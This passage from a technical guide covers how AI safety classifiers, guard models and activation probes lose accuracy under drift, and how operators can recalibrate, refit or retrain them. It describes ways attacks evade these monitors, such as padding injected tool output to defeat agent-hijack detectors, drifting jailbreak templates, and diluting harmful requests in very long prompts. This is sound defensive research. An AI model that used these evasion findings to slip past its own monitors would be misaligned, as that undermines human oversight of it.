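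The operator can also use the same weights to reset the threshold. Suppose an old sample of 1,000 harmless requests contains 900 in English and 100 in Thai, and harmless traffic is now half English and half Thai. Each English request gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each Thai request a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The operator sets the threshold so that the requests that score above it carry 1% of the total weight. If the harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in English and 1 in Thai, the threshold rises from 2.59 to 3.08. Leaving it at 2.59 would give a false-positive rate of 3%.

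At the new threshold, the detector flags 0.1% of harmless English requests but 1.9% of harmless Thai ones. An operator who wants equal treatment needs a separate threshold for each language, and enough harmless examples in each language to set it.

Large weights make the estimate less precise because a few items count for so much. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

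In the example it is 360, so the 1,000 old requests are about as informative as 360 new ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that this loss makes the achieved error rate more variable. Formal guarantees can be even more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in which most items have a weight near 1 but a small group has a weight of 21. A guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as it would be if the sample were 21 times smaller.

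Reweighting the old sample cannot account for a kind of traffic that the sample lacks. If it had no Thai requests, for example, there would be none to give more weight to. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that its method requires anything possible in the new traffic to have been possible in the old traffic too.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels for each item, such as "harmless", "harmful" or both, and chooses a threshold so that the set contains the true label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends this to weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by its importance weight w(x) and gives the new item a weight as well. If the weights are exact, the coverage guarantee holds on the new traffic.

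In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, usually with an old-versus-new classifier like the one DetectShift uses. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new items and assigns an item probability g of being new, that item's weight is g/(1 − g).

Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers from the monitoring experiment. The method used 300 harmless calibration prompts, estimated their weights by training a separate classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using embeddings, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The embeddings had so many dimensions (768 to 4,096) that this classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, it gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so all 300 weights were set to the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights have no effect, and coverage hardly improved.

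The effective sample size looked ideal, at about 300 out of 300, because the method had stopped reweighting, so the usual warning sign of a low value did not appear. To find out why, Leong randomly split unchanged traffic for Text-Moderation into "old" and "new" halves. The classifier still separated its training examples with 94% accuracy, but its AUROC on other examples was 0.53, close to guessing. An operator can run the same check before trusting any weights.

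Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, prevented the weights from collapsing. Coverage on public jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128.

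These gains are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so the test was not a pure covariate shift. Llama Guard's effective sample size after the repair was only about 20. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, and a detector that always answered "harmless or harmful" would have perfect coverage but be useless. For most operators, weighting by a few known groups, such as languages, is safer than deriving weights from thousands of embedding dimensions, and a fresh harmless sample is better than either for setting the false-positive rate.

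Methods that use only unlabelled new data also need such assumptions. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, reset the thresholds of image classifiers by comparing the distribution of confidence on old and new images. This worked well on several natural shifts, including one from photographs to sketches that had lowered coverage from 90% to 64%. But they note that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled examples in general.

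### New interfaces

A guard may also receive familiar harms in an unfamiliar format. For instance, a company might add an agent that calls tools, so the guard has to judge a log of the agent's actions instead of a chat message. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a confidence threshold survives this kind of change. Their guard judges an item itself if its confidence is above the threshold and sends everything else to a person or a stronger model. They set the threshold on development data so that the guard would handle at least 80% of items itself.

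On three benchmarks with new log formats or new written policies, a version of the guard without special calibration training handled only 34%, 42% and 41% of items. The rest, about 60%, would have gone to a review queue planned for at most 20%. Another version, trained to match its confidence to its reliability across several formats, handled 73%, 78% and 76%.

The first version was more accurate on the items it did decide, with F1 scores of 80% to 88%, compared with 67% to 82% for the second, partly because it decided only the easiest items. Sending more unfamiliar cases to reviewers may be sensible, but the operator should choose the size of the queue before launch.

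Temperature scaling on the development data worked much worse than the calibration training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the new benchmarks was 18.5 percentage points with temperature scaling and 7.9 with the training.

An operator with a frozen guard can still reset the confidence threshold for each interface. This requires only unlabelled items, because the operator can measure the share of items above a given confidence without knowing the correct answers. The operator does need labels to find out how many of the automatic decisions are wrong, and should check a sample of those decisions before letting the guard act alone on the new format.

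## When harmful content or the policy changes

An operator can keep false positives within a set limit using only a sample of current harmless traffic, but recall also depends on the harmful traffic and on the policy that defines it. When attackers change their content or a company revises its policy, the detector can become so much worse at ranking harmful content above harmless content that recalibration cannot recover the lost recall within that limit.

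### A new kind of harmful request

Take again the attackers' wording that scores 1.5 on average, instead of 3.61. The example detector catches only 20% of these requests at its threshold of 2.33, and lowering the threshold helps only at a high price:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall, old requests | Recall, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 97.5% | 44% |
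| 1.28 | 10% | 99% | 59% |
| 0.22 | 41% | almost 100% | 90% |

Restoring 90% recall would require flagging 41% of harmless items. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful and all of them use the new wording, the detector would catch 900 and raise about 41,000 false alarms. Even if only half of the harmful requests use the new wording, reaching 90% recall overall would require flagging about 26% of harmless items.

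The requests are as harmful as before, so their labels stay the same. But the detector has become much worse at ranking them above harmless ones, as Llama Guard 3 did with implied harm in the robot instructions.

When a new threshold cannot fix the problem, a second signal still can, because it adds information that the score lacks. For example, perplexity provided such information for the SAA attacks that internal detectors missed. If no second signal helps, the operator needs a detector that scores the new requests differently.

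### Stricter policies and wider ones

A policy revision changes the labels but not the items. The operator can adapt by moving the detector's threshold only if the items that are harmful under the new policy score higher than the rest.

Suppose a harassment detector gives ordinary messages an average score of 0, insults 3.61 and threats 7.22, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy forbids only threats, a threshold of 5.94 catches 90% of them and flags 1% of insults. If the company later forbids insults too, the operator can lower the threshold to 2.33, which catches 90% of insults and nearly every threat, and flags 1% of ordinary messages. The operator can reverse this change in strictness just as easily by raising the threshold back to 5.94.

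Adding a category to the policy changes what the detector must find. Suppose the company also forbids requests for fake product reviews. These counted as harmless in the training data, so the detector may score them like any other harmless request. In that case, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests would catch only 1% of fake-review requests, and catching 90% of them would mean flagging 90% of harmless requests too.

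Recalibrating a frozen detector is just as hard when the policy starts to permit something it used to forbid. Suppose a policy forbids questions about drug doses and questions about where to buy drugs. The dose questions score 4 on average, and the buying questions score 3. The company later permits the dose questions because the answers can prevent overdoses. To catch 90% of the buying questions, the operator needs a threshold of 1.72, which still flags 99% of the dose questions.

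Many real revisions combine the two. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) contrasts X, which permits consensual adult content if the user labels it properly, with Reddit communities that require posts suitable for a general audience. How explicit a post may be is a question of strictness, but the labelling requirement is a separate condition that a detector reading only the post's text could not apply at any threshold.

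If a detector scores each category of harm separately, the operator can respond to a stricter rule on sexual content by lowering only that category's threshold. With a single score for all harms, lowering the threshold would also flag more borderline violence and fraud.

### Does the score measure severity?

The harassment example assumes that threats score higher than insults. Training a detector only on "harmful" and "harmless" labels doesn't ensure that ranking, because it rewards an accurate probability that the item breaks the rules. Under a policy that forbids both, an unmistakable insult might score 0.99 and an ambiguous threat 0.6, and both scores could be perfectly calibrated. If the company then permits insults, the operator needs to flag the threat at 0.6 and pass the insult at 0.99.

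Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, FlexBench, to measure this problem. Human annotators, helped by a language model, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses into five levels of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict policy permits only benign items, the moderate policy also permits low-severity ones, and the loose policy also permits moderate-severity ones. For the open guard models, the researchers used separate validation data to choose a new threshold for each policy. The table gives F1 on the prompts, plus a row calculated for a detector that flags everything.

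| Detector | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The share of prompts that count as harmful falls from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, which lowers F1 even if a detector ranks the prompts equally well. Comparing detectors within a column is therefore safer than comparing one detector's scores across a row. Llama Guard 3's result under the strict policy is the same as it would get by flagging every prompt.

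FlexGuard, the researchers' own model, is trained to give a severity score from 0 to 100. It beat Qwen3Guard by only 1 point under the strict policy but by 11 under the loose one, where the detector has to separate moderate from high severity. On chatbot responses, however, FlexGuard led by 6.7 points under the strict policy and by less than 3 under the other two, so an ordinary guard with a new threshold can sometimes follow a looser policy fairly well.

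To train FlexGuard, the researchers had a language model score each example against a written severity scale, adjusted the scores to agree with the original harmful or harmless label, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on the adjusted scores. A comparison of training methods suggests that severity information matters. On prompts, the same model trained on the two labels averaged 64.3 across the three policies. Spreading those labels randomly over the range from 0 to 100 gave 64.6, so a finer scale alone barely helped. Training on the severity scores gave 77.9, and further reinforcement learning raised this to 81.8.

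A severity score also lets a company set a threshold before anyone has labelled data under the new policy. Thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, taken directly from the written scale, gave F1 scores of 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6 on prompts, close to the results with thresholds fitted to validation data. On responses under the loose policy, however, the fitted threshold scored more than 5 points higher. The benchmark is entirely in English, and its severity levels reflect one set of definitions, so a company that defines severity differently would have to check the order for itself.

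An operator can run that check before a new policy takes effect, because the items stay the same. Reviewers relabel a stored sample under the new rules and plot the ROC curve again. If a stricter policy mostly changes the labels of items that scored just below the old threshold, lowering the threshold will probably work. It probably won't if the changed labels are scattered across the whole range of scores. The sample needs enough examples of any new category, but the operator may not have stored them if the category was rare or seemed unimportant.

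Vendors can also change what a detector covers. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because the list of hazards had changed along with the model. A customer who upgrades such a guard adopts both a new policy and a new scoring function, and should relabel the test items before comparing versions.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Attacks can also change until a detector misses them, even if the policy stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happened with jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled ten templates a day, favouring those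 that were popular or gaining votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

A three-billion-parameter language model was fine-tuned on data from the first month and then frozen. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate shows how much of this loss a new threshold could repair. Piet and colleagues report fixing this rate but do not explain how they chose each threshold. Over the nine months, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks, while a detector retrained every week on correct labels missed 0.3%. Because both had the same false-positive rate, the difference comes from how they rank inputs, and adjusting the frozen detector's threshold without exceeding that rate would not remove it.

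At a false-positive rate of 1%, the frozen detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.2%. An operator who could accept a rate of 1% instead of 0.1% would catch about half of the jailbreaks the frozen detector otherwise misses, without retraining it. The results at 0.1% are imprecise, because that rate amounts to roughly two harmless prompts a month and the frozen detector's result varied by about 2 percentage points between training runs.

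The decline is small compared with the fall from 90% to 20% in the worked example, perhaps because these were public templates, many of them variations on familiar role-play, and because the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The result is better evidence about the gradual turnover of popular jailbreaks than about a determined attacker.

### When a detector can label its own training data

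Weekly human labels for every prompt would be far too expensive, so Piet and colleagues also tried self-labelling:

1. Train the detector on one month of human-labelled prompts.
2. Let it label all of the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct.
4. Retrain, and repeat every week.

This worked as well as retraining on correct labels. Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. New attacks resembled recent ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise most of them, and each round of training then enabled it to recognise slightly more.

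The method was much less reliable when it started with less data or was retrained less thoroughly. The table gives recall for the standard setup and three variations.

| Set-up | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
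| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| New final layer only, rest of the model frozen | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Self-labelling barely improved the detector when it started with one week of labels and was retrained monthly. Retraining only a final layer on top of a frozen model, using self-generated labels, made the detector slightly worse. The same layer did very well when trained on correct labels, so the decline came from label errors rather than the small size of the update.

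Retraining on only the half of the prompts about which the detector was least certain, to save computation, also backfired. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.8%, compared with 99.8% using all the data and 98.0% with no retraining. Uncertain prompts are the most informative for a human to label, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly.

Self-labelling is unlikely to handle a sudden change. Piet and colleagues tested the continually retrained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from their data, AutoDAN and GCG. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers, so it would label most of these attacks harmless and then train on those labels. The same would happen with the new wording in the worked example, where four out of five labels would be wrong.

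For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues suggest looking at what a prompt does instead of how it is written. When a chatbot gives an answer that a moderation model classifies as harmful, their system separates the jailbreak template from the request inside it. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends them to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the template is probably a jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts.

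On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all attempts, so it is better suited to finding new templates for people to label than to replacing the detector. It needs several extra model calls for each suspicious prompt and can act only after the chatbot has answered.

### Cues that do not carry over

A detector can fail on new traffic because it never learned what makes an item harmful. Abbasi and colleagues tested for this with detectors of hijacked AI agents. They trained five kinds of detector on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and applied them to 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested them on others. The table gives AUROC on AgentDojo.

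| What the detector uses | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its old threshold, the detector based on behaviour and tool names flagged 22.4% of normal sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Changing the threshold can't make such a detector useful, because the sessions it flags would still be about as likely to be hijacked as sessions picked at random.

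The control shows that the problem lies in what the detectors learned, not in any inherent difficulty of classifying the AgentDojo sessions. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of normal training sessions but only 5% of hijacked ones, apparently because different templates generated the two groups. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no normal ones. A text detector can get a nearly perfect score on either benchmark by recognising how the benchmark's makers wrote the data.

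A monitor that Abbasi and colleagues did not train transferred much better. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, is a prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. This suggests that judging an action against the user's goal transfers better than recognising surface features, although the result may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Despite the good ranking, its alerts were not usable without adjustment. Its built-in rule flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of normal ones, which gives a precision of under 10% if 2% of sessions are hijacked.

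The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their tasks, how their attacks were built and what counts as a successful hijack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure. In another test, which isolated the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in AgentDrift's own test sessions from the detector that uses the sequence of tools. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A version trained with a random fifth of the tool names hidden did better, with an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-positive rate of at most 7%. An operator who expects an agent to gain new tools could train the detector this way from the start.

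The researchers also tried to recalibrate without labels. They removed one domain, such as banking or email, from the training data, then used 200 unlabelled sessions from that domain to set a new threshold that would flag the same share of sessions as before. This kept the number of alerts manageable, but the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, depending on the domain. A review team would have little reason to suspect that the detector was missing most attacks.

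Attackers can exploit a superficial cue once they know about it. Several AgentDrift detectors had learned that the text returned by tools tends to be shorter in hijacked sessions, but an attacker who plants instructions in that text also controls its length. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text lowered recall from 77% to 3% for the detector based on behaviour and tool names, and from 68% to 0% for the one based on the sequence of tools. The researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

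### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Some of the probes for Gemini failed for a more mechanical reason, namely how they combined token scores. When Kramár and colleagues used prompts of up to a million tokens, these probes missed most of the attacks hidden in them.

Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens and each of them scores 10 points higher than an ordinary token. The request raises the average token score by 1 point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. If ordinary token scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, chance moves the average of the longer prompt by about the same amount. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe would catch about 10% of these attacks, even with a threshold set for long prompts. Dilution can therefore lower scores and also stop the probe from reliably ranking attacks above harmless prompts.

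An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it can have the same problem. If it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request receives 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and about 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens. The table gives the results for long prompts.

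| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The ten-token window is a compromise between the two extremes. The probe computes a weighted average within each window and takes the highest result, so distant code cannot dilute the request and a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found a similar one. Both designs performed nearly as well on long prompts as a probe trained on long prompts, without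 the 22-fold increase in training cost.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and prompts with intermediate scores go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. An operator can add this second stage without changing the probe's weights. It helps only with attacks that get intermediate scores, because attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless are not sent to the language model.

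Fixing the length problem did not make the probes robust in general. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the first group and 21% of the second.

### When the underlying model changes

A detector that uses another model's activations or embeddings can stop ranking harmful requests above harmless ones when that model changes, even if the requests and the policy stay the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's embeddings to recognise toxic comments, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50.

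The classifier's confidence hardly reflected this. Its average confidence fell from 85% to 73%, a relative drop of only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%. This happens because a linear classifier's confidence depends on how far an item lies from the boundary between the classes. Random changes to the embedding can push an item far onto the wrong side, where the classifier is just as confident as it was on the right one. An operator who monitored average confidence could easily miss the failure.

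However, Sahoo and colleagues did not update a model. They simulated an update, mainly by adding random noise to each embedding and rescaling it to length 1. They describe the noise at which the classifier failed as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. Their formula implies something much larger. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about

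0.02 × √896 = 0.6,

or 60% of the embedding's length, which corresponds to a turn of about 31 degrees. It is not surprising that this ruins a classifier.

The paper reports a similar collapse when the same small vector is added to every embedding. This is harder to explain, because the change should move a linear classifier's scores by nearly equal amounts and leave their order almost intact. The paper lists the size of drift in real updates as unknown, so its advice to retrain after every update goes further than its evidence.

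Real updates have had milder effects. In Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, AUROC barely moved, but the false-positive rate got worse. To test whether a simple model could explain this, they shifted and stretched the old harmless scores to match their mean and standard deviation after the update, then recalculated the false-positive rate at the old threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Shifting and stretching preserve the order of the scores, so a new threshold could repair most of the damage.

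Some real updates harm the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes on 2,520 combinations of probe and update. According to Shire and Kim's summary, fine-tuning the underlying model often made a probe stale, meaning its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same after fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, caused no comparable drop by itself.

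The type of update can therefore warn of a problem, but the operator still needs to test the detector. An operator who has kept labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and plot the ROC curve again, with no new labels. This quick test shows whether the scores have merely shifted or the detector now ranks harmful and harmless prompts less accurately, before the new model receives any traffic. It cannot reveal attacks that appeared after the operator collected the prompts, so the operator needs to add prompts from recent audits regularly.

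## Refitting part of the detector, and deciding to retrain

If no threshold gives enough recall within the false-positive budget, the operator can still repair the detector without training a new one. The table lists the options from least to most demanding. The label counts are rough estimates and exclude the labels needed to test the result.

| Repair | Access needed | Labels for fitting |
|---|---|---|
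| Thresholds for each segment | Scores | Harmless items from each segment |
| New policy prompt | The guard's instructions | None |
| New probe or final layer | The model's internal state | Hundreds |
| Partial fine-tuning | The weights | Hundreds to thousands |
| Full retraining | The weights and the training data | Tens of thousands |

### Separate thresholds for separate segments

A segment is any part of the traffic that the operator can pick out automatically, such as a language or a product. For the service whose harmless requests score 0 on average in English and 1 in Thai, suppose that harmful requests score 3.61 higher than harmless ones in both languages, and that half of the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones are in each language. A single threshold of 3.08 then flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 82% of harmful ones (70% in English and 94% in Thai). Using the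 language as a second signal, with thresholds of 2.33 for English and 3.33 for Thai, also flags 1% of harmless requests but catches 90% of harmful ones in both languages.

Guards with a separate score for each harm category allow the same repair. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reflection AI classifier with 14 such scores. With one threshold for all categories, set to flag 5% of safe requests, it caught 88% of requests related to grooming but only 61% of those about chemical weapons. An operator who worried most about chemical weapons could lower the threshold for that category alone. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates in real use may differ from those on the paper's benchmark. On that benchmark, the default threshold of 0.5 flagged 11.6% of safe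 requests.

False alarms add up across categories. If each of 14 thresholds flagged a different 1% of harmless requests, the guard would flag 14% of them. If the overall limit is 5% and the categories share it equally, each can flag at most 0.36%. Showing with 95% confidence that a category stays below that rate requires about 840 harmless items with no false alarms. The same harmless items can be used for all 14 categories because each item gets a score for every category.

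### Rewriting the policy prompt

Some guards read the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules by editing text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reason about the policy before they give a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them for new or fast-changing harms and for companies with too few examples to train a classifier. It also warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than these guards, and that the reasoning takes time and computation. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a similar internal model should review.

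These guards often misapply complicated policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which an item counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made the policies harder in stages. Each of 1,000 conversations came with a list of rules, and the guard had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually about six. The first version of each policy had around 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third restated everything in invented vocabulary so that a guard could not rely on what it had learned in training. The table gives the share of conversations for which the guard named exactly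 the right rules.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

An operator who needs only a safe or unsafe verdict would see fewer errors than this. Judging one rule at a time helped most with exceptions, partly because the researchers organised the relevant parts of the policy around each rule. This method averages 16 to 33 calls per conversation, depending on the policy.

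A guard may also keep enforcing a rule after the operator deletes it. For each unsafe item, *LPG* (2026) removed the rules it had broken from the policy, which made the item acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. An operator who relaxes a policy can run this test on a few dozen items that the change should affect.

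Even rewriting a policy without changing its meaning can alter verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used four small general-purpose models to judge the actions of AI agents. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But rewrites that human annotators certified as equivalent changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front of the policy. Rewording or reordering a prompt therefore calls for the same tests as changing a rule.

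A policy prompt also does little for an operator who can tolerate few false positives, because reasoning guards' scores cluster near 0 and 1. On Ovalle and colleagues' benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's verdicts flagged 8.6% of safe responses and caught about 61% of harmful ones, as calculated from the reported F1. Raising the threshold to flag at most 5% of safe responses cut recall to 31.0%. Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% at the same limit, but it had an advantage because its own developers wrote the benchmark for the policy it was trained on.

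### A new probe on the frozen model

A detector's internal state can contain information that its score leaves out. Most guards started as general language models, which learned a great deal about text before being trained to classify harm. An operator who can read that state can keep all the detector's weights frozen and fit a new probe to it, typically a logistic regression with a few thousand weights.

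Refitting recovers only part of what a model update destroys. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the separation between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in standard deviations. The example detector's separation is 3.61. The paper's probes read the model's state at the end of the chat template, just before the answer. Where fine-tuning had made a model refuse less often, the old probe typically kept 38% of its original separation, and a refitted probe reached 67%. With the same losses, the example detector's recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be 17% with the old probe and 54% with the refitted one. Probes that read the last token of the user's request kept all of their separation, whether old or refitted, so where a probe reads can matter more than how recently the operator fitted it.

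The size of an update is a poor guide to how much it harms a frozen probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned models for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the probe's error was largest after 25 steps in every series, although they had predicted that it would do worse after longer training. An operator therefore still needs to run the test after a small update.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a complete maintenance system around refitted probes:

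1. The guard gives its usual verdict, safe or unsafe.
2. A probe reads the guard's internal state and estimates the probability that this verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One probe handles safe verdicts and another handles unsafe ones.
3. If the probability is above 50%, the system flips the verdict.
4. A monitor counts doubtful verdicts in unlabelled traffic, separately for safe and unsafe ones. It raises an alarm if either count stays above its normal level.
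5. After an alarm, the operator labels an audit of 300 recent items and refits the probes.
6. The new probes have to pass an acceptance gate, a test on 300 other labelled items. Recall may be at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the false-positive rate at most 5 points above.
7. If they fail, the operator enlarges the audit, up to 1,200 labels. If they still fail, the operator fine-tunes the guard.

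Each of the guard's two verdicts has its own probe because evidence against one verdict supports the other. For example, signs of violence in a text suggest a mistake if the guard called it safe, but a correct decision if the guard called it unsafe. Two probes agreed with the policy better than one did in all 60 comparisons.

Sandoval and Topcu first tested the flips alone, with three guards and two datasets. The language model GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying the written policy, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% to 93% of items. Sandoval and Topcu also fitted probes that used only the guard's score as input. The table gives the share of missed unsafe items that the flips caught, and the share of all verdicts that agreed with the policy after the flips.

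| Guard | Dataset | Caught, score only | Caught, internal state | Agreement, score only | Agreement, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 22% | 70% | 87.6% | 92.6% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 6% | 38% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 81% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 10% | 35% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 3% | 29% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
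| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 45% | 55% | 92.3% | 93.3% |

This directly compares recalibrating a guard with refitting part of it, because a probe that reads only the score does little more than choose a new threshold. Across the evaluations, including a second one against human labels, the score-only probes caught between 9 and 49 percentage points less of the missed content. The guard had confidently judged many of the missed items safe, so their scores looked like those of harmless items.

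The comparison does not hold the false-positive rate fixed. With the internal-state probes, Llama Guard's false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF and fell from 4.1% to 2.6% on WildGuardMix. But both false positives and missed harms lower agreement, and agreement was higher with the internal state in all six cases, so the extra detections did not come merely from flagging more.

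### A hundred simulated drifts

To test the whole process, Sandoval and Topcu ran Llama Guard 3 on recorded traffic from WildGuardMix. They gradually added items from a harm category absent from the probes' training data, such as fraud or disinformation, up to 30% of the traffic. Ten categories with ten random seeds each gave 100 episodes.

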